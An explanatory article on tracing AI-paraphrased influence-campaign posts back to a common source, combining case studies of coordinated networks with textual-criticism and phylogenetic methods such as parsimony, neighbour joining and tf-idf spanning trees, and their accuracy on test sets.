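# Tracing AI-paraphrased texts back to a common source

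## What does it mean for differently worded AI texts to share a source?

A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue a passage one word or piece of a word at a time. These models can easily paraphrase a text, restating it in other words while keeping its meaning. Anyone can now use one to turn a single message into hundreds that have hardly a phrase in common, and post them under hundreds of names. A reader who comes across them later may want to know whether hundreds of people wrote them independently or they all came from one person's message.

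Editors of ancient works face a version of this problem. They usually have no original, only manuscripts that disagree with one another, and they try to work out which scribe copied from which. Biologists reconstruct the descent of species by similar reasoning. For AI texts, the source text is the text from which someone made a set of differing versions, whether or not a copy of it survives. Each of those versions is a variant.

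### Copied messages and reworded ones

Alethea's *PromptPasta* (2025) describes a network of at least 400 accounts on X (formerly Twitter) that used language models to post variations on a few political messages. The accounts only replied to other people's posts, often within 5 to 15 minutes, and averaged 390 replies a day. Many praised the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt. The phrasing changed from reply to reply, but "honest" and "transparent" repeatedly appeared together.

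Alethea has a commercial interest in warning that such campaigns are getting harder to catch, because it sells software for detecting them, and its account of the network ends by inviting readers to request a demonstration. The evidence of coordination is still fairly solid. Most of the accounts were opened in batches on the same dates, and some had the same profile picture. The Insider, an investigative news outlet, reported on a later study of the network, which found that about 80% of the accounts were opened in September and October 2024 and that a quarter of the posts appeared at a rate of more than 200 words a minute.

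In copypasta, the older technique, many accounts post the same block of text. A program can find it by exact matching, which checks whether the same text has appeared elsewhere. If the operators add an emoji or change a word, the program can accept matches that differ by a few characters. Neither check catches a full paraphrase. According to *TeleTwin* (2026), a study that simulates discussion on the messaging service Telegram, most detectors of coordinated accounts depend on surface overlap (copied text, identical links, repeated hashtags) or on closely timed posts. Alethea's software picked up the network mainly through account details and posting behaviour. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) still found campaigns that relied on copypasta.

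For a closer look at what rewording changes, Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, made the paraphrases themselves. They started from about 690,000 posts carrying the hashtags of two disinformation campaigns: #StopTheSteal, about the 2020 US presidential election, and #Plandemic, about COVID-19. To find the copied messages among them they computed an embedding of each post. An embedding is a list of numbers computed from a text so that texts with similar meaning get similar lists. The usual measure of likeness between two embeddings A and B is their cosine similarity,

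A·B / (‖A‖ ‖B‖),

which reaches 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. Dash and colleagues linked posts that scored at least 0.9 and took the resulting clusters as copypasta.

They then asked gpt-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, for ten paraphrases of each copied post. They told it to keep the length and meaning, reuse as few words as possible, reorder the parts, and leave hashtags and common phrases alone. One source text falsely claimed that the vaccine was more dangerous than the virus, and listed thrombosis, embolism, stroke, heart attack, blindness and death. The paper prints three of the ten paraphrases of this text. All three merge the first two items into "blood clots" and keep the other four in their original order, despite the instruction to reorder.

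Dash and colleagues measured lexical diversity with the type-token ratio, V/N, where V is the number of different words in a text and N is the total number of words. ("The cat saw the dog" has five words, four of them different, so it scores 0.8.) Paraphrasing raised the ratio by 44% on average and lowered semantic similarity by about 7%. Because the model was prompted to swap words, the 44% increase mostly confirms that it followed the prompt. The ratio also doesn't measure how much of the content survives, and the vaccine example shows that a list of harms can stay nearly intact when the vocabulary changes.

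There is only limited evidence that rewording makes a campaign more persuasive. In a preregistered experiment, Dash and colleagues showed sets of ten posts to 1,200 people in the United States, divided into three groups. For one group, seven of the ten posts repeated a campaign message word for word; for another, seven paraphrased it; the third group was the control. People who saw the paraphrases perceived more public agreement with the campaign's broad false narrative than the control group did, by 1.727 on the study's scale (95% confidence interval 0.246 to 3.208). For the identical posts, the difference from control was 1.200, with an interval that included zero. When the researchers compared the paraphrase and identical-post groups directly, perceived agreement was 0.527 higher with paraphrases, but the interval ran from −0.960 to 2.015, so the data do not support the claim that paraphrasing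 works better than copying.

Neither identical posts nor paraphrases significantly raised belief in the claims across the whole sample, but an exploratory analysis found that paraphrases raised belief in the exact claim more among Republicans than among Democrats. Identical posts made people less willing to share, while paraphrases had no detectable effect on sharing. Based on these results, the clearest benefit of paraphrasing for someone running a campaign is probably that it gets posts past matching software.

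### Five kinds of common source

The researchers chose what the variants in the experiment have in common, so everyone knows what it is. Outside the laboratory, "one source" can mean at least five things: the same source text, the same prompt (the instruction someone gives to a model), the same model, the same operator (the person or organisation behind the texts), or the same reported event. Each row below shows an invented pair of texts that share one of these origins and none of the other four.

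| Common origin | How the texts came about | One text | The other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source text | Two strangers find the same leaflet, and each has a different model rework it under different instructions | "People on shifts can only get to the library on Sundays, and the heating is on regardless. Keep it open." | "Sunday opening costs little, as the building stays warm anyway, and shift workers have no other free day." |
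| Prompt | Two strangers take "Give two reasons to walk to work" from a public list and use different models | "It costs nothing, and you arrive awake." | "Walking keeps you fit. It also takes a car off the road." |
| Model | Two strangers use one model for unrelated jobs | "Here's to a year of warmth, laughter and quiet joy." | "Warmth, speed and quiet reliability for your kitchen." |
| Operator | One firm serves two clients, with a different model and prompt for each | "The harbour toll is a tax on fishermen." | "I changed soap in March and my skin has cleared up." |
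| Reported event | Two people see the same hailstorm, and each has a different model tidy up their own notes | "Hail took out the glasshouse roof at about four." | "When I got off the tram, the botanical garden had hardly a pane left." |

Real cases are rarely this clear. When someone pastes a message into a prompt and asks for rewordings, as Dash and colleagues did, the prompt contains the source text, so the rewordings share both. The network that Alethea found may have had no source text. Alethea's name for the technique, PromptPasta, refers to posts that go back to a common prompt, and a prompt such as "reply in support of the press secretary" would be enough to produce replies like the ones it collected. The accounts also contradicted each other. In July 2025, after the Justice Department announced that it would not release a "client list" from the Jeffrey Epstein files, some accounts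 defended the decision and others attacked it. Alethea attributes this to models picking up trends from news and social media, but several prompts or several operators would also explain it. In any case, the contradictions are hard to reconcile with hundreds of rewordings of one fixed message.

The evidence about which model was used was also weak. One account posted what looked like a canned error message, and Alethea's staff got an identical message from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Alethea treats this as only suggestive, which seems right because it links one post to a family of models that anyone can use.

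Programs that try to recognise AI writing do badly on paraphrases. Dash and colleagues ran five of them on the #StopTheSteal posts. Averaged over the copied posts and the paraphrases, the detectors labelled between 51% and 64% correctly, where guessing would give 50%. One of them got 99% of the copied posts right but only 5% of the paraphrases, because it labelled nearly everything as human. Even a perfect detector would only establish that a model had written each post. Grimme (2026), in *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams*, objects that judging messages one at a time ignores the links between them.

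Two texts can also share an operator and nothing else. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes one cluster of X accounts that posted ChatGPT-written comments on American technology policy, and another that falsely complained that their ChatGPT data had been compromised. As far as OpenAI could tell, its models wrote none of the complaints. It still judged that both clusters probably belonged to one network, because accounts in the second kept amplifying accounts in the first and both quoted the same stranger's post within a few hours. The wording of the posts would not have suggested this link. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) also warns that one operator may use several AI models at different stages of its work, so signs of two models do not imply two operators.

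Coverage of the same event is probably the most common innocent explanation for similar texts, and the hardest to distinguish from a shared source text. On 8 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had shut down Russian and Iranian influence operations. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) mentions seven fake authors and almost 100 articles in the Iranian operation. So does The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026), in a summary that the newspaper marks as AI-generated. Both relied on OpenAI's published account for these figures, so in those details the stories share a source text as well as an event.

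Textual critics' methods are for working out whether texts share a source text. A shared detail that two writers are unlikely to invent separately, such as the library's heating in the leaflet example, is evidence that they do. A model's favourite phrases or an account's activity during office hours may be excellent evidence of something other than a shared source text.

### Star, chain and mixed histories

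Two variants can come from one source text in different ways. In a star, every variant comes directly from the source, while in a chain, each variant comes from the one before. A mixed history combines both patterns and may include what textual critics call contamination, the mixing of two or more sources in one text.

```
star:    source → A      source → B      source → C
chain:   source → A → B → C
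mixed:   source → A → B      source → C      C + another text → D
```

Researchers who need test data usually build stars, which are sets of texts all reworded directly from one source, because they are easy to make. In *Unmasking information manipulation* (2023), Richard, Giordani and colleagues had ChatGPT rephrase each of 300 short messages ten times, which gave 3,000 pairs of a source and its rewording. They work for VIGINUM, the French government service that monitors foreign interference online.

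Actual operations are more varied. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes several that used its model Claude. In one, a network of about 70 fake news sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo within three minutes of each other, with the tone adjusted for each region. This looks like a star, though the timing doesn't prove it, since the operators could have derived the articles from one another beforehand. A fake Malaysian news site had Claude rewrite genuine reporting several times before publishing it. If each rewrite started from the previous one, this was a chain, and the public saw only the final version. A former editor-in-chief of the Russian state outlet Sputnik Moldova used Claude to turn local news, polling data and opposition politicians' posts into Russian-language articles,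 which other outlets then echoed. Any article that combined several of these sources was already contaminated before other outlets echoed it.

How the texts were derived affects what we can infer from a resemblance between them. In a chain, where B paraphrases A and C paraphrases B, a slip made in A will tend to reappear in B and C. In a strict star, where each text paraphrases the source directly, a slip made in A can't pass to B, so if both contain it, the same slip happened twice.

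Two of the three printed vaccine paraphrases begin with some form of "heads up", a phrase the source text does not contain. If the paraphrases form a star, each derived separately from the source, then the model came up with the same idiom twice independently. This is convergence, a likeness not inherited from a common ancestor. But the prompt asked for all ten paraphrases at once, so the model had the earlier ones in its input when it wrote the later ones. The second "heads up" could therefore be copied from the first, and the wording does not show which explanation is right.

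### Detecting, grouping and reconstructing

"Tracing" such texts covers three tasks, and success at one does not guarantee success at another.

Detection means determining whether texts have a common source. The alternative explanation for their similarity is always that people writing about the same thing say similar things. Testing this explanation requires background texts on the same subject that do not come from the source, to measure how similar texts are without it. Richard and colleagues included 3,000 pairs of unrelated messages on similar topics in their test set for this purpose.

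Grouping tries to sort a mixed collection of texts, such as a day's posts about an election, into sets that each hold the variants of one source. A program can produce clearly separated sets without detecting shared sources. For example, it would probably put all eyewitness accounts of a hailstorm in the same set even if they were written independently, which would be correct only if the aim were to sort by subject.

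Reconstruction tries to recover the source text's content, and perhaps even its wording. The three vaccine paraphrases are a useful test because the original is available. Someone who had only the paraphrases could recover the claim and the items from stroke to death in the right order, but could not know that "blood clots" had been two separate items. If they chose the opening by majority, they would wrongly pick "heads up", which appears in two paraphrases, over the source's "Remember", which appears in only one.

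## How do textual critics and biologists infer descent from shared changes?

Editors of old texts distrust majority votes like the one that picks "heads up" in the vaccine paraphrases. Suppose four copies of a work survive, and three have "Tuesday" where the fourth has "Thursday". If the three all go back to one lost copy, they count as only one piece of evidence for "Tuesday", against one for "Thursday". So before choosing between readings (a reading is the wording a copy has at a given place), an editor tries to draw the stemma, the family tree of the copies.

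### The common-error method

The classic method for drawing a family tree of manuscripts is named after the German classical scholar Karl Lachmann (1793–1851), but he gets too much credit for it. According to Roelli's *Handbook of Stemmatology* (2020), many scholars developed the method over more than a century, and another German classicist, Paul Maas, gave the most systematic account of its rules in 1927.

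In this method, only shared errors count as evidence that copies belong to the same family. Suppose the original had "nine", copies K and L also have "nine", and copies M and N have "mine". M and N probably descend from one copy in which a scribe misread the word, because two scribes are unlikely to have made the same mistake independently. K and L may not be closely related, because two careful scribes working centuries apart would both copy "nine" correctly.

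This is easy to get wrong. In 1872 the French philologist Gaston Paris, while setting out the method, wrote that if four manuscripts regularly agree in two pairs, each pair must have its own lost ancestor. That follows only if both pairs share departures from the original. (Critics call any such departure an "error", even when a scribe was deliberately improving the text.)

A useful error is also one that two scribes are unlikely to make independently and a later scribe is unlikely to correct. Seneca's *Apocolocyntosis*, a satire on the dead emperor Claudius, survives in three main manuscripts, S, V and L. Where S has "ac talibus" ("and such"), V and L have the meaningless "actibus", so they probably form a family. They also share "nimium" ("too much") where Seneca wrote "mimum" ("mime"), but any scribe might swap a rare word for a common one, so this agreement alone would be weak evidence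 of a family. S can't be the source of the other two, since it has a garbled line of verse that is correct in both of them. All three have a form of "fama" ("fame") in place of "Fabam", part of a Roman theatrical idiom, which points to a lost common ancestor that already had the mistake.

The editor has to recognise errors before having the tree, although the tree is supposed to help in recognising them. Roelli compares the work to a spiral, in which each pass through the material improves on the last. Editors who accept only errors they are sure of also have few places in the text to work with. Jacques Froger, an early advocate of computers in textual criticism, complained in 1968 that editors were building stemmata on a ridiculously small number of such places.

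In 1926, the Benedictine monk Henri Quentin proposed grouping manuscripts by all their differences, without first deciding which readings were errors, and only then working out which way the copying went (Jurczak, 2026, *Testing stemmata against the evidence*). Most computer methods follow the same order.

### Turning texts into traits

Howe and Windram (2011), in *Phylomemetics*, describe the computer procedure. Researchers line up the texts so that corresponding words fall in one column, treat each column as a trait, and feed the table to an unmodified program that biologists use to build evolutionary trees. Alignment software lines up the texts by inserting gaps until they match as well as possible, so a word that one scribe left out becomes a gap in its column. A misplaced gap makes the tree-building program compare unrelated words.

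Coding the columns takes some judgement. Kapitan (2025), in *A digital perspective on the role of a stemma*, marked up the differences among thirty manuscripts of an Old Norse saga and used a script to number the readings, with the same number wherever copies agreed. The tree program accepted at most eight symbols, so Kapitan kept to the major differences. A better reason to be selective is that, according to Bordalejo (2015) in *The Genealogy of Texts*, tables that preserve medieval spelling, word division and capitals give inconclusive results because those things vary so much anyway.

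Here are four invented versions of a sentence, which differ in five places:

- A: The old ferry left Hull at nine carrying forty people home.
- B: The old ferry left Hull at nine carrying fifty people home.
- C: The small ferry left port at ten carrying forty people home.
- D: The small ferry left port at ten carrying fifty people north.

### Counting changes

Under maximum parsimony, the best tree is the one that explains the table with the fewest changes. Leaving aside which end is oldest, four texts can form three different two-way branching trees, depending on which text is paired with A. This one pairs A with B:

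```
A           C
 \         /
  o-------o
 /         \
B           D
```

On this tree, a single change along the middle branch, from "old" to "small" or the reverse, explains the first place where the texts differ. If A is paired with C instead, both words occur on both sides of the middle branch, which requires at least two changes. The same is true of "Hull" and "port", and of "nine" and "ten". The passenger numbers, however, fit a tree that pairs A with C, and require two changes on the other trees.

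| A | B | C | D | Changes if AB–CD | Changes if AC–BD | Changes if AD–BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| old | old | small | small | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Hull | Hull | port | port | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| nine | nine | ten | ten | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| forty | fifty | forty | fifty | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| home | home | home | north | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | | | | **6** | **8** | **9** |

The tree that pairs A with B and C with D needs the fewest changes, six. It would need only five if every place fitted it, but the passenger numbers require one more. Perhaps two copyists made the same change, or one of them took the number from somewhere else. "North", like any word found in only one text, adds one change to every tree's total, so it can't be used to choose between them.

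For larger sets, counting the changes on a tree is no harder, but there are far more trees to compare. Five texts allow 15 trees, ten allow 2,027,025, and thirty, the size of Kapitan's collection, allow more than 10³⁶. Programs therefore usually start from one tree, rearrange its branches and keep any rearrangement that lowers the count, so they can miss the best tree. If several trees tie, Kapitan's software can produce a consensus tree, which summarises the groupings they share.

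### Working from distances

Neighbour joining starts from the number of differences between each pair of texts. For the ferry sentences, the numbers are 1 for A and B, 2 for C and D, 3 for A and C, 4 for B and C, 4 for B and D, and 5 for A and D.

Joining the closest pair first seems natural, but it can go wrong when some texts have changed much more than others. Imagine a different set of four in which A and B really are a pair, as are C and D, but someone has heavily rewritten B and D. The distances might be 3 for A and C, 5 for each true pair, 6 for A and D and for B and C, and 9 for B and D. A and C are closest only because both have stayed near their ancestors. To correct for this, neighbour joining computes, for every pair of texts i and j,

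Q(i, j) = (n − 2) d(i, j) − Σₖ d(i, k) − Σₖ d(j, k),

where n is the number of texts, d is the distance between two of them, and each sum adds up one text's distances to all the others. The program joins the pair with the lowest Q. In the rewritten set, both true pairs score −24 and every other pair scores −22, so the correction works.

For the ferry sentences, the distances from A, B and C each add up to 9, and those from D to 11. That gives Q(A, B) = 2 × 1 − 9 − 9 = −16 and Q(C, D) = 2 × 2 − 9 − 11 = −16, while the remaining pairs score −12 or −10. Neighbour joining thus finds the same tree as parsimony. With more texts, the program replaces the joined pair, i and j, with a new point u, sets d(u, k) = ½[d(i, k) + d(j, k) − d(i, j)] for every remaining text k, and starts again. This is much faster than searching through trees. However, a distance records only how many places differ, so an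 editor can't trace a branch back to the particular words that differ.

Compression offers a distance that needs no alignment. File compressors save space by storing a repeated string once and pointing back to it. If C(x) is the size of text x after compression, and C(xy) is the compressed size of x and y run together, the normalised compression distance is

NCD(x, y) = [C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y)).

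The normalised compression distance is close to 0 when the second text adds almost nothing new, and close to 1 when knowing one text hardly helps to compress the other. Two texts that take up 1,000 and 1,100 bytes separately and 1,300 together have a distance of (1,300 − 1,000)/1,100, or about 0.27. However, an ordinary compressor only detects repeated characters, so it treats a synonym as entirely new text.

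Bayesian methods take more work to set up than parsimony because the researcher must specify how likely each kind of change is along a branch and how plausible each tree is before considering the texts. The program then estimates the probability of a tree given the texts, which is proportional to P(texts | tree) × P(tree). The result is a range of trees with their probabilities, whereas parsimony gives only the trees that require the fewest changes. The accuracy of those probabilities depends on how realistic the assumed model of copying is.

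### Testing the branches

Bootstrapping is the usual way to check how much a tree depends on a handful of places. The program draws places at random from the table, putting each one back after drawing it, until it has a new table of the original size. Some places appear more than once and others not at all. The program then builds a tree from the new table, repeats the process hundreds of times, and reports how often each grouping appears.

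For the ferry sentences, an exact calculation shows that the tree with A beside B is the single best in about 80% of draws and the tree with A beside C in 9%, with ties in the rest. With fifty places in the same proportions, the first figure would be close to 100%.

Jurczak built trees from resampled data for a medieval Latin prologue that survives in seven copies. Two of the copies paired up in 98% of the trees. A third, R, joined copy B in 42% and copy P in 45%, so its position is unresolved. In a saint's life with 54 manuscripts, six of the editor's twelve families appeared in at least 93% of trees, but the large family at the top of the editor's stemma appeared in fewer than 10%.

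A high score means that the grouping doesn't depend on a few places, but the grouping can still be wrong. If a scribe rewrote one sentence and the table splits it into six places, the program counts that one change as six independent pieces of evidence, which inflates the score.

### Finding the root

None of the trees so far has a direction. The root of the ferry tree could lie on any of its five branches, and moving it changes which texts form families. With the root on the middle branch, A and B form one family and C and D another. With the root on the branch leading to A, the original had "old", "Hull" and "nine". The wording A and B share is then the original wording, so they are no more a family than K and L were.

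Finding the root of the tree requires evidence beyond the pattern of agreement. Biologists often add an outgroup, a species known to have branched off earlier, and put the root where it attaches. Editors can judge which readings are original. Jurczak describes a ninth-century life of the emperor Louis the Pious in which the direction of the tree depends on two passages found in only three of the manuscripts. The modern editor judged them authentic, which implies that the other branch dropped them. If he had judged them to be additions, he would have grouped those three manuscripts as a family.

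Dates and places also help to establish descent. In Kapitan's tree, five manuscripts from nineteenth-century Iceland sat next to two seventeenth-century manuscripts that were in Copenhagen when the five were written. Kapitan suggests that all five derive from a printed edition of 1829, which used one of the Copenhagen manuscripts. The edition was not among the texts in the table, so the tree alone could not have shown its role.

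### When the reasoning holds

Howe and Windram write that these methods can be used on anything people copy, as long as copying introduces changes and later copies inherit them. In tests where volunteers copied a text in a prearranged order, the results generally agreed with the known history.

Changes have to be rare as well as inherited, because frequent changes overwrite earlier ones and produce more coincidental matches. They also have to occur independently of one another, or one event counts many times. And the texts have to be similar enough to align, since otherwise there are no corresponding positions to compare.

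Some shared changes are also better evidence of shared descent than others. *Stemma* (2026), a paper that borrows this reasoning to trace the origins of AI models, calls this quality "genealogical informativeness". Plain parsimony gives an ordinary slip, such as "fifty" for "forty", the same weight as a bizarre one. An editor or a weighted version of the method can correct for that.

More data doesn't always solve the problem. If two texts have each changed a great deal, the changes they share by coincidence can outnumber those that either shares with its real relatives. Parsimony then joins the wrong pair, and a longer text makes that pairing look better supported. Biologists have known since the 1970s that this can happen.

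### Mixed sources and networks

In a tree, every copy has one parent, but a contaminated copy has more than one. Howe and Windram distinguish two forms of contamination. A scribe may switch to a different source partway through, or consult several sources throughout. The second form is especially troublesome when the scribe is good, because he can replace each source's mistakes with correct readings from another and so remove all the errors that would have shown where the copy came from. The copy may then look like the best manuscript of all, a problem for which Maas thought there was no remedy.

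Researchers can partly account for a scribe who switched sources by building separate trees from successive sections of the text and looking for a copy whose place changes from tree to tree. To find where the switch happened, they can test each position in the text, compare how often the copy agrees with one candidate source before and after it, and choose the position where the difference is largest. Howe and Windram report that this approach, which came from the study of recombining genes, has worked very well on manuscripts.

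Network methods allow the lines to rejoin. For the ferry sentences, a network would show a rectangle with A, B and C at three corners and D on a short stalk from the fourth. The long sides, three units each, separate A and B from C and D. The short sides, one unit each, represent the passenger numbers, which separate A and C from B and D. The network shows every distance between the texts exactly, which no tree for these sentences can do.

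The rectangle shows that the evidence conflicts, but either contamination or convergence would produce it. Telling which one did usually requires going back to the words. Jurczak examined the apparatus (the printed list of differing readings) of Jordanes' *Getica*, a sixth-century history of the Goths. One manuscript shared 22 departures from the edited text with the first group of manuscripts alone, 22 with the second alone, 34 with the third alone, and 37 with the second and third together. Agreements spread so widely seem unlikely to be coincidence. Theodor Mommsen, who edited the work in 1882, had put this manuscript in the first group, while a recent editor gives it its own branch, with contamination.

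### Bédier's objection

In 1928 the French medievalist Joseph Bédier reported that 105 of the 110 stemmata he had collected split into exactly two branches at the top. When there are three branches, agreement between two of them usually settles the original reading, but when there are only two and they disagree, the editor is free to choose. Bédier found the number of two-branch trees implausible and suspected that editors were unconsciously arranging their trees to keep that freedom. He recommended printing one good manuscript and correcting only its obvious mistakes.

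One reply is that the loss of manuscripts tends to produce two-branched trees. Camps, Randon-Furling and Godreau (2025) simulated this process in *On the Transmission of Texts*. At every step, each simulated manuscript had a fixed chance of being copied and a fixed chance of being lost, and the program then drew the tree that an ideal editor would recover from the survivors. With settings that matched what survives of Old French tales of chivalry, 60 to 64% of the trees had two branches at the top, even though no editor had interfered. Among 117 published stemmata, the figure was 77%, with an interval of 65 to 86%.

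This shows that Bédier was wrong to treat so many two-branched trees as suspicious in itself. Camps and colleagues say that it also settles the controversy, but the simulated share of two-branched trees is still below the real share, and well below the 95% in Bédier's collection.

Part of the gap may come from the way people and programs build trees. Suppose three scribes copy the same manuscript independently. Sooner or later two of them make the same slip, or the third changes a word and leaves the other two in agreement. Jurczak shows that a method that searches for the best-supported tree will tend to group those two together, and that this is almost certain to happen in a long enough text. Parsimony programs behave similarly. Bordalejo and colleagues had never seen a three-way split in any of the trees they had computed for real texts. An editor can avoid inventing families this way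 by requiring more support for a grouping than chance agreements would produce.

Even if a hundred reworded variants of a message form a star, a standard program will probably present them as a series of two-way splits. Readers could easily mistake these splits for stages in the history of the campaign.

Bédier was also right that the top of a stemma is its weakest part. Jurczak compared the top division in fourteen editions of late antique and early medieval Latin works with the readings the editors had printed. The readings supported four of the divisions, contradicted four and left six undecided. The readings of the *Lai de l'Ombre*, the short French poem that started Bédier's doubts, gave a firm unrooted tree. Bédier's two families and Quentin's three branches both fit that tree, with the root in different places (though Quentin also thought that one manuscript had two sources). The two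 men disagreed mainly about the root, which agreements between manuscripts can't settle.

### What a tree can't show

Critics and biologists can detect a lost ancestor only where two surviving lines of descent split. Suppose the source gave rise to a copy, that copy to another, and so on through five lost copies to D, with nothing else descending from any of them. All the changes made along the way now appear only in D, so comparing it with A, B and C can't show whether "north" came from whoever wrote D or from someone four copies earlier. For this reason, the trees that Camps and colleagues drew from their simulations contain only the surviving copies and the latest ancestors they share. In the best-fitting simulations, the latest common ancestor of the survivors was typically two copies removed from the original. Likewise, a reader could not tell from the articles published on the fake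 Malaysian news site how many times Claude had rewritten them.

Surviving ancestors cause a different problem. *Predicate Logic as a Modeling Language* (2013) points out that most biological programs put every surviving text at the tip of a branch, although one surviving manuscript may well be a copy of another. Bordalejo gives the example of three manuscripts of an Old Norse poem, each copied from the one before. The program correctly placed them side by side, but scholars needed evidence from outside the text to know that they formed a chain.

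The most serious limit for tracing AI texts is that these programs will build a tree from unrelated texts. Given four posts about a harbour toll, a bar of soap, a hailstorm and a library, a program that can code them at all will return a tree, or several tied ones. Two independent reports of the same hailstorm could even be paired with a high bootstrap score. This rarely matters to an editor because, as Bordalejo notes, stemmatology starts from the judgement that the documents contain the same work, and comparing unrelated texts would be pointless. With anonymous posts, that judgement is in dispute. It needs a separate test, because a tree is built on the assumption that its texts have a common origin and so can't be evidence that they do.

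## How accurate are these methods when the true copying history is known?

Nobody knows the true stemma (the tree showing which copy was made from which) of most old works, so a computed one usually can't be checked. To test the methods, researchers have had volunteers copy a text by hand while someone recorded who copied from whom. They then gave a program only the finished copies and compared its tree with the record.

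### Texts copied by hand

One of the best-known test sets with a known copying history is Parzival, which Matthew Spencer and colleagues published in 2004. Volunteers copied the opening of an English translation of the medieval German poem of that name. The set has 21 texts, of which the testers withheld five to represent lost manuscripts, and each copy had only one source. Heinrichi, which Teemu Roos and Tuomas Heikkilä described in 2009, is harder. It has 67 versions of an old Finnish text of roughly 1,200 words about the death of Bishop Henry. The organisers withheld 30 versions, cut long passages from some of the rest to imitate damage, and had a few volunteers mix sources. The University of Helsinki has put data from a public challenge in this field online, with the true history and the scoring rules, so anyone can test a new method.

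The withheld texts make scoring awkward. A program may add lost ancestors to its tree, but there is no way to match them one by one with the missing texts. The average sign score avoids the problem by looking only at the surviving texts, three at a time. If d(A, B) is the number of links between A and B in the true tree, and d′(A, B) the number in the computed tree, then the score for the texts A, B and C is

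u(A, B, C) = 1 − ½ |sign(d(A, B) − d(A, C)) − sign(d′(A, B) − d′(A, C))|.

Suppose text A is closer to B than to C in the true copying history. The computed tree scores 1 if it also puts B closer, ½ if it puts B and C equally far from A, and 0 if it puts C closer. The tree's score is the average over all such triples. A tree with randomly shuffled labels would average 50%, or slightly more if there are many ties, so a score in the fifties is little better than chance.

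In *Computational Stemmatology* (2024), a master's thesis in applied mathematics, Zammit scored a range of methods on both sets, most of them from PAUP*, a standard program for building evolutionary trees. Zammit also tried an approach that Marmerola, Oikawa and colleagues proposed in *On the Reconstruction of Text Phylogeny Trees* (2016), which doesn't require the texts to be aligned. A program counts every word and every run of two or three words in each text, then multiplies each count by a factor that is larger when fewer of the texts contain that word or run. The resulting weights are known as tf-idf, and the program measures how close two texts are by the cosine similarity of their weights. It links the closest texts first, skipping any link that would close a loop, until all the texts are connected in a minimum spanning tree. In such a tree, one surviving text can be the parent of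 another, and any number of copies can branch from the same text, but the tree cannot include lost ancestors.

| Method | Parzival | Heinrichi |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour joining with bootstrapping | 84.4% | 59.6% |
| Neighbour joining | 81.5% | 63.3% |
| Maximum parsimony | 77.8% | 67.2% |
| UPGMA (assumes that all lines change at the same speed) | 71.6% | 52.5% |
| Tf-idf with a spanning tree | 71.6% | 82.3% |

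Bootstrapped neighbour joining did best on Parzival but poorly on Heinrichi. Tf-idf tied for last among these methods on Parzival but did best by a wide margin on Heinrichi. Each set is a single tree, so these results don't establish which method is better in general.

Zammit suggests that the spanning tree did better on Heinrichi because many of its texts had more than two copies. That is plausible, but the two approaches measure distance and build the tree differently, so we can't tell from the scores which difference mattered. Running neighbour joining on the tf-idf distances would have helped to separate these effects. The scoring method may also favour spanning trees. If many copies come straight from one surviving source, a spanning tree can represent this exactly. A program limited to two-way splits has to place some of the copies closer together than others, and it loses half a mark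 for every triple where it does this.

Two trees are a small sample. In *Copystree*, Pompei, Loreto and Tria (2018) collected 24 by turning the copying into a game. Over two days, students in Rome retyped passages of 55 to 111 words under time pressure. The software showed each passage as an image with blots or missing letters, then passed the results on to other players to copy. The students behaved much like scribes. Some corrected earlier players' typing errors, and in a passage from Christopher Marlowe's *Hero and Leander* the same new words appeared independently in separate lines of copying.

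Pompei and colleagues built trees from these texts with neighbour joining and two related methods, and scored them in two ways. First, they took the texts four at a time and checked whether the tree paired them correctly, as in the ferry example. On average, 10 to 19% of these foursomes were wrong, compared with about 50% in randomly drawn trees. Second, they measured the share of inner branches that contradicted the true tree, which was 30 to 51%, compared with 74 to 85% for random trees. The methods got the broad shape mostly right but put many single texts in the wrong place. Accuracy varied far more between sets of copies than between the three methods, which performed about equally well.

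### Finding the links and finding the source

Marmerola and colleagues replaced the volunteers with a program, which let them test on a much larger scale. They started from 2,073 Reuters news articles of 350 to 700 words. The program swapped words for synonyms, introduced or corrected misspellings, and added or removed adjectives, adverbs and whole sentences. The number of edits between a text and its copy ranged from 5% to 50% of the word count. This produced 15,000 trees of 10 to 50 texts each, with no texts withheld.

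Of the three distances compared, tf-idf worked best. The other two were the compression distance and edit distance, which here counts the words someone would have to insert or delete to turn one text into the other. Even with the heaviest editing, 94 to 98% of the links in the tf-idf spanning trees were correct if direction is ignored.

Distances can't show the direction of copying, so Marmerola and colleagues used a separate rule to find the root. They added up the lengths of the paths from each text to all the others and chose the text with the smallest total, which is always somewhere in the middle of the tree. In a star of five texts with links of length 1, the source has a total of 4 and every copy has a total of 7, so the rule picks the source. But in a chain A → B → C → D → E, the totals are 10, 7, 6, 7 and 10, so the rule picks C even though A is the source.

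On the edited news articles, with tf-idf and the heaviest editing, this rule found the true root in about 30% of trees, compared with the 2% expected by chance for a tree of 50 texts. The chosen text was usually only one link away from the true root. In trees of 50 texts, the true root was the chosen text or one of its direct neighbours 78% of the time, which left six to seven candidates on average. A root that is off by one link reverses only that link, so around 90% of the links still pointed the right way.

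The same rule almost never found the source on Wikipedia. Marmerola and colleagues took the revision histories of 859 articles, merged identical revisions, and started a new branch wherever an editor had restored an earlier version. Most of the histories were still mostly chains. Using edit distance, the program got about 88% of the links right, but it found the first revision in less than 1% of the trees. Picking a revision at random would have been right in 10% of the trees with ten revisions. Because the rule picks a revision near the middle of the tree, it does worse than guessing when the source is at one end.

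A program can learn to recognise roots from examples. Marmerola and colleagues trained classifiers on the vocabulary of texts from trees with known roots, then tested them on trees that started from other articles. For the news articles, the success rate rose to between 96 and 99%. Their explanation is that people wrote the originals and one program made all the edits, so the classifier only had to pick out the human text. For Wikipedia, the better of two classifiers found the root in 46 to 55% of trees. First revisions tend to be shorter and cover less, which helped the classifier identify them.

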